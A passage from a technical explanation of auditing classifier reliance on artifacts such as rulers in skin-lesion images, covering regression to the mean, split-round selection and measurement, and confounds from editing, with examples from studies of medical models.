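where $\mu$ is the mean gap, $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation of the true effects and $\sigma_e$ that of the disturbances. Here $r$ is 0.2, so only a fifth of an image's distance from the mean is real. An auditor can estimate $r$ without knowing either standard deviation, because it equals the correlation between the gaps from two independent rounds of editing.

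The remedy is to select the images with one set of rulers and positions and to measure them with another. If $W$ is the set of $k$ images with the largest gaps in the first round, the figure to report is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in W}\Delta_i^{(2)}$$

where $\Delta_i^{(2)}$ is the gap in the second round. Swapping the two rounds and averaging the results uses the data more fully.

The second-round figure of 1.0 is a fair estimate for the selected images, but it is too low for the images that the ruler truly affects most. In the example, their average effect is about 1.5, and the first round missed many of them. Averaging five rulers per image in the first round improves the selection and raises the second-round figure to about 1.3.

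Both the rulers and their positions should differ between rounds. If each image receives only one ruler, the images at the top of the list may be those that got the ruler with the strongest effect. If the ruler covers the same part of the lesion in both rounds, a change caused by hiding the lesion can repeat and look like reliance on the ruler. Placing a patch of plain skin in the same position would reveal this error.

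Two studies suggest that editing the text, apart from the artifact itself, can cause much of a measured gap. *Compared to What?* (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 written medical cases and checked whether a language model's answer changed. It then left the gender unchanged and paraphrased one sentence in each case, which should make no difference. Each edit flipped about 15% of the answers. Many of the cases that flipped when the gender changed might therefore have flipped after any rewording.

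*ModaLens* (2026) replaced the images in 3,199 medical cases with substitutes and asked a model the same question about both images. The answer flipped in 8.5% of cases in the quarter whose substitutes were most similar to the originals, and in 14.5% in the quarter whose substitutes were least similar. Some flips were probably correct, because the true finding sometimes differed between the two images, but the flip rate still rose with the distance between them after the study adjusted for this. In an audit of rulers, the largest gaps may likewise occur in the images that the edit changed most. Plotting the gap against the size of the pixel change would help check this.

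Bender and colleagues searched thousands of visual features for those that drove the fireboat classifier. They first used a simple approximation of the classifier to predict which edits would flip its decision. They then generated the edited images, ran the real classifier on them and checked that the intended feature had changed. The water jet had the most predicted flips, 444, of which 92 remained after these checks. A feature automatically labeled "hertfordshire" had the second most, 309, of which only 4 remained.
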